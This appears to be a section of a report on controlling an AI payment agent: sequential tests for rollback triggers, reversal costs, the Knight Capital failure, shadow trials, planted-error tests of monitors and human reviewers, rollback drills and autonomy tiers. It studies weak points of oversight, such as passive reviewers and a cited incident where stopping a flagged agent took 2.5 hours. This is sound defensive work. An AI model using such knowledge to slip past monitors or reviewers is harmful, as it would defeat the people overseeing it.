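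A canary release still exposes some people to any fault in the new version. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) argues that a team should therefore watch the results continuously and end the trial as soon as the new version proves worse. With ordinary statistical tests, however, continuous checking raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

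When there is no real difference, a statistical test set at 5% raises a false alarm 5% of the time, provided it is run only once. If a team runs it every minute and rolls back at the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm rises with each check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this with tests designed for a single use.

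In 100 simulated comparisons between identical groups, tests were run after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A sequential test, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole trial, raised none.

Sequential tests do this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. After 1,000 observations, the paper's formulas give a margin of error of about 8.7 percentage points around a group's results, compared with 4.3 for a test used once. A sequential test therefore takes longer to find small differences, but it can find large ones almost immediately. In real trials at Netflix, it took about 65 seconds to detect a delay in starting videos and about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken at least 30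 minutes. They also added a rule for ending a trial when any remaining difference is too small to matter, because a trial of a good version could otherwise run forever.

The payment company could use a simpler sequential test, based on a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose 1% of payments are normally wrong and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. It starts with a score of 1 and checks payments under the new rule one by one:

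- For a wrong payment, it multiplies the score by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10.
- For a correct payment, it multiplies the score by 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91.

The company stops using the rule if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is still 1%, the chance of this happening is at most one in 20, however many payments the company checks. Two wrong payments among the first 18 would be enough to bring the score to 20. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the company would need to check about 30 payments on average before the score reached 20.

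Watching more measurements also produces more false alarms. With 12 independent measurements, each tested once at the 5% significance level, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements.

### How often triggers are wrong

Published figures on false rollbacks are rare, and the best ones come from companies describing their own systems. At Meta, the false-positive rate of release checks fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. KL and colleagues give no formula for the rate, but two senior engineers who reviewed 500 failed checks got a similar result. The rate fell partly because teams could replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see how many real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Better default settings also helped, because most teams never changed them.

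*Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that Microsoft uses to stop faulty releases in its Azure cloud. In the part of Azure that runs customers' work, the system caught all the serious faults, and about 8% of its decisions to stop a release were wrong. In the part that manages it, the system caught 99.8% of serious faults, and about 5% of its decisions to stop a release were wrong, though that 5% is based on only two false alarms among 39 incidents.

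By comparison, 86% of the payment company's holds are false. A faulty release affects many machines in the same way and soon produces plenty of evidence, while the company has to judge most payments one by one. Rollback triggers that look for patterns across payments can therefore be more accurate than the company's holds.

Even a low rate of false alarms disrupts a busy system. At Meta, each one paused or reversed a release, which delayed the releases waiting behind it and left more machines running a mixture of versions. Engineers who saw too many false alarms stopped investigating them. Meta measures the problem partly by checking whether someone tried the same change again after a rollback. The payment company could do the same. If it recalls a payment and then sends the same amount to the same account a week later, the alarm was probably false.

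Figures on failed rollbacks are even scarcer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 15.2% of incidents by rolling back and 13.0% by correcting a configuration. The 15.2% counts rollbacks that worked, and a failed one would presumably be counted under whatever eventually solved the problem. Some organisations have never tried their rollback procedures. In a case study, *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026) describes release software that does not change a database until it has saved a copy, but nobody has ever restored one of the copies.

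### The cost of reversing 400 payments

If the payment company's new rule is faulty, 40 of the 400 payments are wrong. As before, each attempt to reverse a payment costs $100 and recovers an average of $1,200 if the payment was wrong. Reversing a correct payment gains nothing, because the company still owes the money.

The company can narrow the search to the 60 of the 400 payments that came from invoices with split account numbers. If the rule is faulty, 36 of those are wrong. The agent is due to make another 600 payments that day, about 90 of them from such invoices. Delaying a payment costs $14, and preventing a wrong one saves $900. The last column of the table is the cost divided by the benefit, ignoring the agent's ordinary errors for simplicity.

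| Response | Cost | Benefit if the rule is faulty | How likely the fault must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the 90 suspect payments still to come | $1,260 | $48,600 | 3% |
| Stop all 600 payments still to come | $8,400 | $54,000 | 16% |
| Reverse the 60 suspect payments now | $6,000 | $43,200 | 14% |
| Reverse the same 60 a day later, if the delay halves recovery | $6,000 | $21,600 | 28% |
| Reverse all 400 now | $40,000 | $48,000 | 83% |

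The company should stop the suspect payments even on very weak evidence, but it needs considerably stronger evidence before it reverses any. The 83% in the last row makes the full reversal look better than it is. A full reversal costs $34,000 more than reversing only the 60 and recovers only $4,800 more, so it is the worse choice even if the company is certain the rule is faulty.

The narrow reversal depends on the links between actions and records that Ding and colleagues recommend. They conclude that the vast majority of the agent systems they surveyed could not narrow down which decisions to repair after someone found a bad record. A company with such a system would have to reverse all 400 payments or none.

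So far, the calculation leaves out the suppliers whose correct payments the company reverses. Let *q* be the probability that the rule is faulty, *n* the number of payments reversed, *b* the number of those that are wrong if it is, *c* the cost of each attempt, *g* the amount recovered from each wrong payment and *v* the harm to a supplier from each false rollback. Reversal is worthwhile if:

*q* > *n*(*c* + *v*) / (*b*(*g* + *v*))

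If each false rollback does $200 of harm to a supplier, the company should reverse the 60 payments only if the fault is more than 36% likely, compared with 14% if it ignores harm to suppliers. Reversing all 400 is never worthwhile if each false rollback does more than about $22 of harm. A false rollback that causes a small supplier to miss its payroll could easily do more than $1,550 of harm, and if the average harm were that high, even reversing the 60 would do more harm than good.

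Five phone calls, which take half an hour, can remove most of this uncertainty. If the rule is faulty, three in five of the suspect payments are wrong, so there is only a 1% chance that five chosen at random would all be correct. Six people could call all 60 suppliers in an hour, and the company could then reverse only the 36 wrong payments. Reversing payments in bulk makes sense when there are too many to check before the money disappears.

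Tallam proposes that permission to act on a condition should include permission to compensate if the condition later proves false. If a company paid an invoice on the condition that the account belonged to the supplier, and it turned out not to, staff could recall the money without asking again. This saves time, but the recall shouldn't be automatic, because it might cost more than it recovers.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

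The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software release. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's eight servers for sending customers' orders to stock exchanges still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. For a new trading programme in 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg but reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned on the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

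Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, but the staged installation could not reveal the fault because the new programme's orders only began on 1 August. When the market opened that day, seven servers worked correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

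Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the same fault began there too. The SEC doesn't say how much this added to the loss.

The staff had assumed that the new code was the problem and the old version was safe. They had also reversed only part of the change, and the orders still used the flag in its new meaning. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains that a software release combines code, settings, database structures and passwords, which teams need to version and install together. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a recovery plan for an agent cover flags and routing as well as the agent's earlier configuration.

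Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting its servers from the market, even before anyone knew the cause. This would have interrupted service to customers, but the 45 minutes of trading cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned, and that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Senior staff saw unusually large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software that sent orders.

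From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. The payment company can use a similar comparison as a trigger without knowing what might go wrong. If the agent pays out more in an hour than the invoices it has received justify, the software should stop it and call someone.

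### When to correct forward

Rollback is usually the better choice when the earlier version worked and the change hasn't affected anyone outside the organisation. Google warns that a team with no way to roll back has to find the fault, write a fix and release it while users are still affected. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) presents a design for agents that work on long tasks. The agent's instructions describe returning to an earlier state as "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". This is reasonable when the software can restore everything the agent has changed, but less so when later work depends on the change, people have relied on it, or the earlier version was faulty too.

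Suppose the agent mistakenly merged the records of two suppliers in January, and staff have since entered 300 invoices under the merged record. Restoring the pre-merge records would delete those invoices or leave them without a supplier record. Creating a second record and moving the right invoices to it takes longer, but is better because it keeps the later work.

Reversing a decision can be unfair as well as expensive once people have relied on it. If an employer's AI system sends a job offer to the wrong applicant, withdrawing it within minutes may cause only disappointment, but if the applicant has already resigned from another job, withdrawing it could leave them unemployed. In that case, the employer may do less harm by honouring the offer and finding a second position for the intended applicant. Similarly, a benefits office that has underpaid claimants should send them the difference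 without first reclaiming the original payments.

If the earlier version is also faulty, rolling back replaces one error with another. The payment company may have introduced its new rule because the old one sometimes misread handwritten account numbers. Restoring the old rule would bring those errors back. Until it has a rule that works, the company can use the new one for ordinary invoices and have a person enter the account number whenever the number is split across two lines.

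## Testing the gate before and during use

The payment company's thresholds depend on figures it would have to measure, such as the 80% of errors its screen flags and the 75% its reviewers stop. Five tests can supply these figures. The company runs the gate alongside its current process without letting it affect payments, plants known errors among real cases, checks a sample of the payments the gate would release, rehearses a rollback, and finally lets the gate control a small share of payments. Until that last step, a faulty gate can't misdirect money. The company repeats the tests while the gate is in use, because the agent, the reviewers and the fraudsters' methods all change.

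### Running the gate without effect

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the agent prepares payments and the screen scores them, but employees keep paying suppliers as usual. The company compares the agent's payments with the employees' payments and checks which errors the screen would have held. The company needs to hide the scores from employees, who would otherwise look harder at the flagged invoices and change the results.

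Over 20 working days, the trial would cover 20,000 payments, about 200 of them wrong. With that many errors, the company could estimate what share of them the screen flags, to within about six percentage points. However, if a forged invoice fools both the agent and the employee, their payments will match, so the company should wait several weeks for complaints before it counts the errors.

Hospitals have used silent trials to find faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85–0.91 in two further silent datasets. A model that screens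 payments could fail in the same way if it were trained on typed invoices and then given photographs of invoices.

A silent trial can also help an organisation choose an AI system's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid a system's results from radiologists in Britain's National Health Service, then used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in healthcare, notes that there is no formal guidance for silent trials.

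### Planting errors among real cases

A company needs cases with known answers to find out whether its reviewers notice errors. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI developers to plant flaws in their agents' work and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They cite two American precedents. Airport security projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples. Outside testers have planted failures to test AI companies' monitoring software, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

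The payment software must block every planted payment, even if a reviewer approves it. It can identify these payments from a list of test cases that neither the agent nor the reviewers can see. The planted account numbers should also belong to the company, so that it keeps the money if the block fails.

The number of errors to plant depends on what the company wants to learn. If a control missed 5% of errors, its chance of stopping 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A control that stops all 59 therefore gives the company 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. If it misses one, the company needs 93 planted errors in total, with no further misses, to reach the same conclusion. The 59-error test suits software that should never fail, such as a rule that holds every payment over $50,000. It is strict, since a control that misses only 1% of errors would fail it 45% of the time.

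Reviewers who stop 75% of errors would almost certainly fail that test, so for them the company should estimate the detection rate instead. For an expected rate *d* and a margin of error *m*, the number of planted errors is:

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*² = 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 72

Reducing the margin of error from ten percentage points to five would take 288 planted errors instead of 72. The 72 errors also have to reach the reviewers. If the company plants 90 errors before the screen, the screen should send about 72 of them to the reviewers, and the same test will show how many the screen misses. The whole gate should stop about 54 of the 90.

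Planting all the test errors at once would make the reviewers look better than they are, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which participants checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half were. If 72 planted errors reached the reviewers in one day, 62% of the cases they held would contain errors, up from 14%. Planting three a day for 24 working days would raise that share only to 18%. Even at that rate, the extra cases would increase the average time in review from 34 minutes to 44.

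The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that almost every AI system caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The seven that no system caught were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A company that plants only wrong account numbers might likewise not find out that its reviewers miss an absent delivery note. It should model the planted errors on its own past mistakes and report the results for each type.

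Reviewers may also recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airport screeners said that some projected images looked artificial and others showed weapons where no terrorist would put them. Tests can be disguised better. Between 2015 and 2018, a crime laboratory in Houston completed 901 test cases that its quality staff had mixed into ordinary work, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. Pistillo and colleagues still expect planted tests to overstate detection, because people who suspect a test behave differently.

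The company has to test the gate as installed. In one American test, hospital staff enter unsafe prescriptions for fictitious patients into their live system and record which ones trigger a warning. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, found that one product scored 94% with every warning switched on. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61% and 69%, depending on the year, and in 2018 their scores ranged from 24% to 100%. The comparison favours the full version because the score counts only the unsafe orders detected, and hospitals may have had good reasons to switch off some warnings. Two of the five researchers work for the product's maker. But the hospitals' scores varied so widely that a vendor's own test result is a poor guide to how the product will perform for a particular customer.

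### Checking what the gate releases

Planted errors can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. To find such mistakes, the company has to check payments that the screen released. The random releases it uses for calibration don't help, because they come from payments the screen would have held.

About 2 of the roughly 940 payments released without a hold each day are wrong. The company would have to check about 1,400 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one error, and about 7,200 to estimate the daily number of errors to within one. At six minutes each, 7,200 checks would take 720 hours.

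Weighted sampling reduces this by checking more of the payments that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the tenth of released payments with the highest scores contains 1.8 of the 2 daily errors. If the company takes half its sample from that tenth and half from the rest, about 2,600 checks give the same margin of error, which is about an hour's work a day over a year. The company then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of released payments, because the sample would contain about 25 errors, or 1%, while the true rate among released payments is 0.2%.

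The saving depends on most errors being in the top-scoring tenth of payments. A new kind of fraud might score low, and 1,300 checks of low-scoring payments could easily miss it. If those checks find nothing, the company can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about two errors a day among the low-scoring payments. Taking nearly the whole sample from the top tenth would find more errors but leave the company less certain about the rest.

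The company should also recheck some payments that reviewers approved. About 4% of those are wrong, so each check is roughly 18 times as likely to find an error as a random check of unreviewed payments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, supports checking both groups. When staff reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, depending on how many errors the AI found. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did. In the combined system, errors that reviewers failed to correct in flagged cases were harder to recover from than errors the AI missed, because flagged cases got no second review.

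### What a low refusal rate means

At a 75% detection rate, the company's reviewers refuse about 10% of the payments they see. If the refusal rate falls to 1%, the agent may have improved, the screen may be holding the wrong payments, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything. The company can't tell which from the refusal rate alone, because it would be nearly the same in all three cases.

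| Each day | Better agent | Poor screen | Passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong payments held | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Wrong payments refused | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of holds refused | About 1% | About 1% | About 1% |
| Planted errors that reviewers stop | 75% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Errors released without a hold | 0.2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Wrong payments that go out | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

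Planted errors identify passive reviewers, and ten are usually enough when the difference is this large. If the reviewers do well, checking a random sample of released payments can show whether the agent has improved or the screen is poor. If the screen is poor, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 6% if the agent has improved. Yu and colleagues couldn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' code because they had no such measure of the code's quality.

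A company shouldn't respond to a low refusal rate by setting a minimum. Reviewers who have to refuse 5% of payments will find some to refuse, even if every payment is correct.

### Evidence that human approval works

One proposed standard for banks would require evidence of this kind before human approval counts as a control. The Agent Reliability Profile, by Hsu and colleagues, is a signed statement that an agent works reliably under specified conditions, which cover its degree of autonomy, setting, kinds of action and controls. It has five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard.

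To claim T2, a bank has to have an approval step in its software and show that reviewers take time, sometimes change or reject proposals, and notice errors. If its records show that reviewers accept proposals automatically, the agent counts as T3. The last column of the table gives reasons not to rely on any one kind of evidence.

| Evidence for T2 | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
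| Time taken to approve | Whether the reviewer had time to read the proposal | The request may have waited unopened |
| Share of proposals edited or rejected | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the agent | It also falls when the agent improves |
| Display of the affected resource and the consequences | Whether the reviewer could have seen the problem | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Quality of a sample of past reviews | Whether the decisions were right | The second reviewer may make the same mistake |
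| Planted errors, blocked from execution | Whether reviewers notice errors | They may be easier to spot than real ones |

By these definitions, the payment company's agent is closer to T3 even if its reviewers are careful, because nobody sees the 94% of payments that the screen releases. For T3, Hsu and colleagues would test the handoff to a person by measuring whether the agent requests it at the right moment, how long the person takes to respond and then to take competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

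Nobody appears to have tested whether this evidence identifies effective reviewers. Hsu and colleagues' working draft contains worked examples but no results from a real agent. They say the cut-offs need trials in practice, and ask whether planted tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also want protections for employees, since a manager could use the results to punish them. Until there are better data, planted errors deserve the most weight, because a reviewer can make the approval times look better by waiting a minute before clicking "approve".

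In its guidance *Human review*, Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate, and to log why reviewers overrode the AI. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback drill tests people and permissions as well as software. For example, a manager might put wrong account numbers into 20 supplier records in a test copy of the payment system, without warning the staff on duty. Colleagues then make 12 ordinary edits to the same records, so the drill also tests whether recovery destroys later work.

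| Measure | How to measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong record to someone reporting it | 3 hours |
| Time to get authority | From the report to permission to reverse the change | 50 minutes |
| Time to restore | From permission to the end of the repair | 25 minutes |
| Share restored | Records with the right account number afterwards | 18 of 20 |
| Later work lost | Colleagues' edits that the repair erased | 3 of 12 |

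If the company timed only the repair, it would report 25 minutes, although the wrong account numbers were in use for more than four hours. Checking records more often and letting the manager on duty approve the repair would save more time than faster repair software, which could shorten only those 25 minutes.

A test copy of the system can't show how a bank would respond, so the company can send a few dollars to a supplier that has agreed to take part and then ask the bank to recall the payment. This would reveal an outdated phone number or a missing form, but not how hard it would be to recover money from a thief, who wouldn't cooperate. Even if ten drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

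There seem to be no published results from rollback drills for AI agents. The closest figures come from an incident at OpenAI, which Pistillo and colleagues recount. Monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another 2.5 hours, almost 90% of the total delay, and stopping a run is only the first step in a rollback. A drill could show how much of such a delay comes from working out what happened and how much from waiting for permission.

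### Starting with a small share

The company can then let the gate control a random 5% of payments. Choosing long-standing suppliers with simple invoices instead would make the gate look better than it is. Over 20 working days, this trial would cover 1,000 payments and about ten errors. Ten errors are too few to measure how well the gate detects them, but the trial would expose practical problems, such as notices that go to the wrong person.

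The trial can't test the queue, because it would send reviewers only about three payments a day. The company should therefore increase the share in steps and measure the waiting time at each step. The ICO also suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long it would be used while developers fix a problem. For the company, that means keeping enough employees who can still process invoices by hand.

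### When to test again

Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a Profile becomes invalid if a new model or a change to the software around it could alter the behaviour the bank tested. It also becomes invalid if the agent gains a more consequential kind of action or loses an important control. In one of their examples, a vendor releases a new model version and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

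The payment company should treat every new model version as a change of this kind. It can first run the new version on a month of stored invoices with known outcomes, then on new invoices without using its output. If its errors are as frequent as the old version's and of the same types, a short test with planted errors may be enough before release. Otherwise, the company should recalibrate the screen and repeat the full planted-error test. It should also test with planted errors when the approval screen changes, even if the agent hasn't, and repeat the rollback drill when it changes its bank or backup system.

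Organisations also have reason to retest their reviewers when the agent improves. In an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants judged letters that a simulated model had marked as targets. When the model was more accurate, they did better overall but were more likely to accept a wrongly marked letter.

Retesting becomes harder as errors become rarer. If the agent made one error a day, it would take about 90 working days for 72 real errors to reach the reviewers. Planting three errors a day would be faster but would also raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from 1.6% to 7%, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. The company could plant fewer and accept a longer test or a wider margin of error.

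### Measures and settings

For rare errors, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting false alerts, missed errors and the reviewing work that alerts create. The table includes these and the other measures the payment company needs. The warning levels in the table are judgements based on the example's figures, and both drill results already justify a change.

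| Measure | In the example | Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds that are justified | 14% overall | Below 3% for one rule | Narrow or drop the rule, unless it guards against a named fraud |
| Payments scored at 3% that prove wrong | 3% | Outside 2–4% in 1,000 payments | Recalibrate the scores |
| Planted errors that reviewers stop | 75% | Below 65% in a test of 72 | The approval screen or the reviewers' caseload |
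| Correct payments that reviewers refuse | None | Suppliers often prove refusals wrong | The evidence reviewers need before refusing |
| Share of holds refused | 10% | A sudden fall | Nothing until planted errors and released samples explain it |
| Errors released without a hold | 2 a day | More than 3 a day | The threshold if they score just below it, otherwise the screen's inputs |
| Average time in review | 34 minutes | More than an hour | The number of reviewers or holds |
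| Time to get authority in a drill | 50 minutes | Longer than the repair | Limits and deputies in the authority map |
| Later edits lost in a drill | 3 of 12 | Any | The restoration method |
| Recalled payments that the company sends again | Not yet known | A rising number | The evidence required for a rollback |
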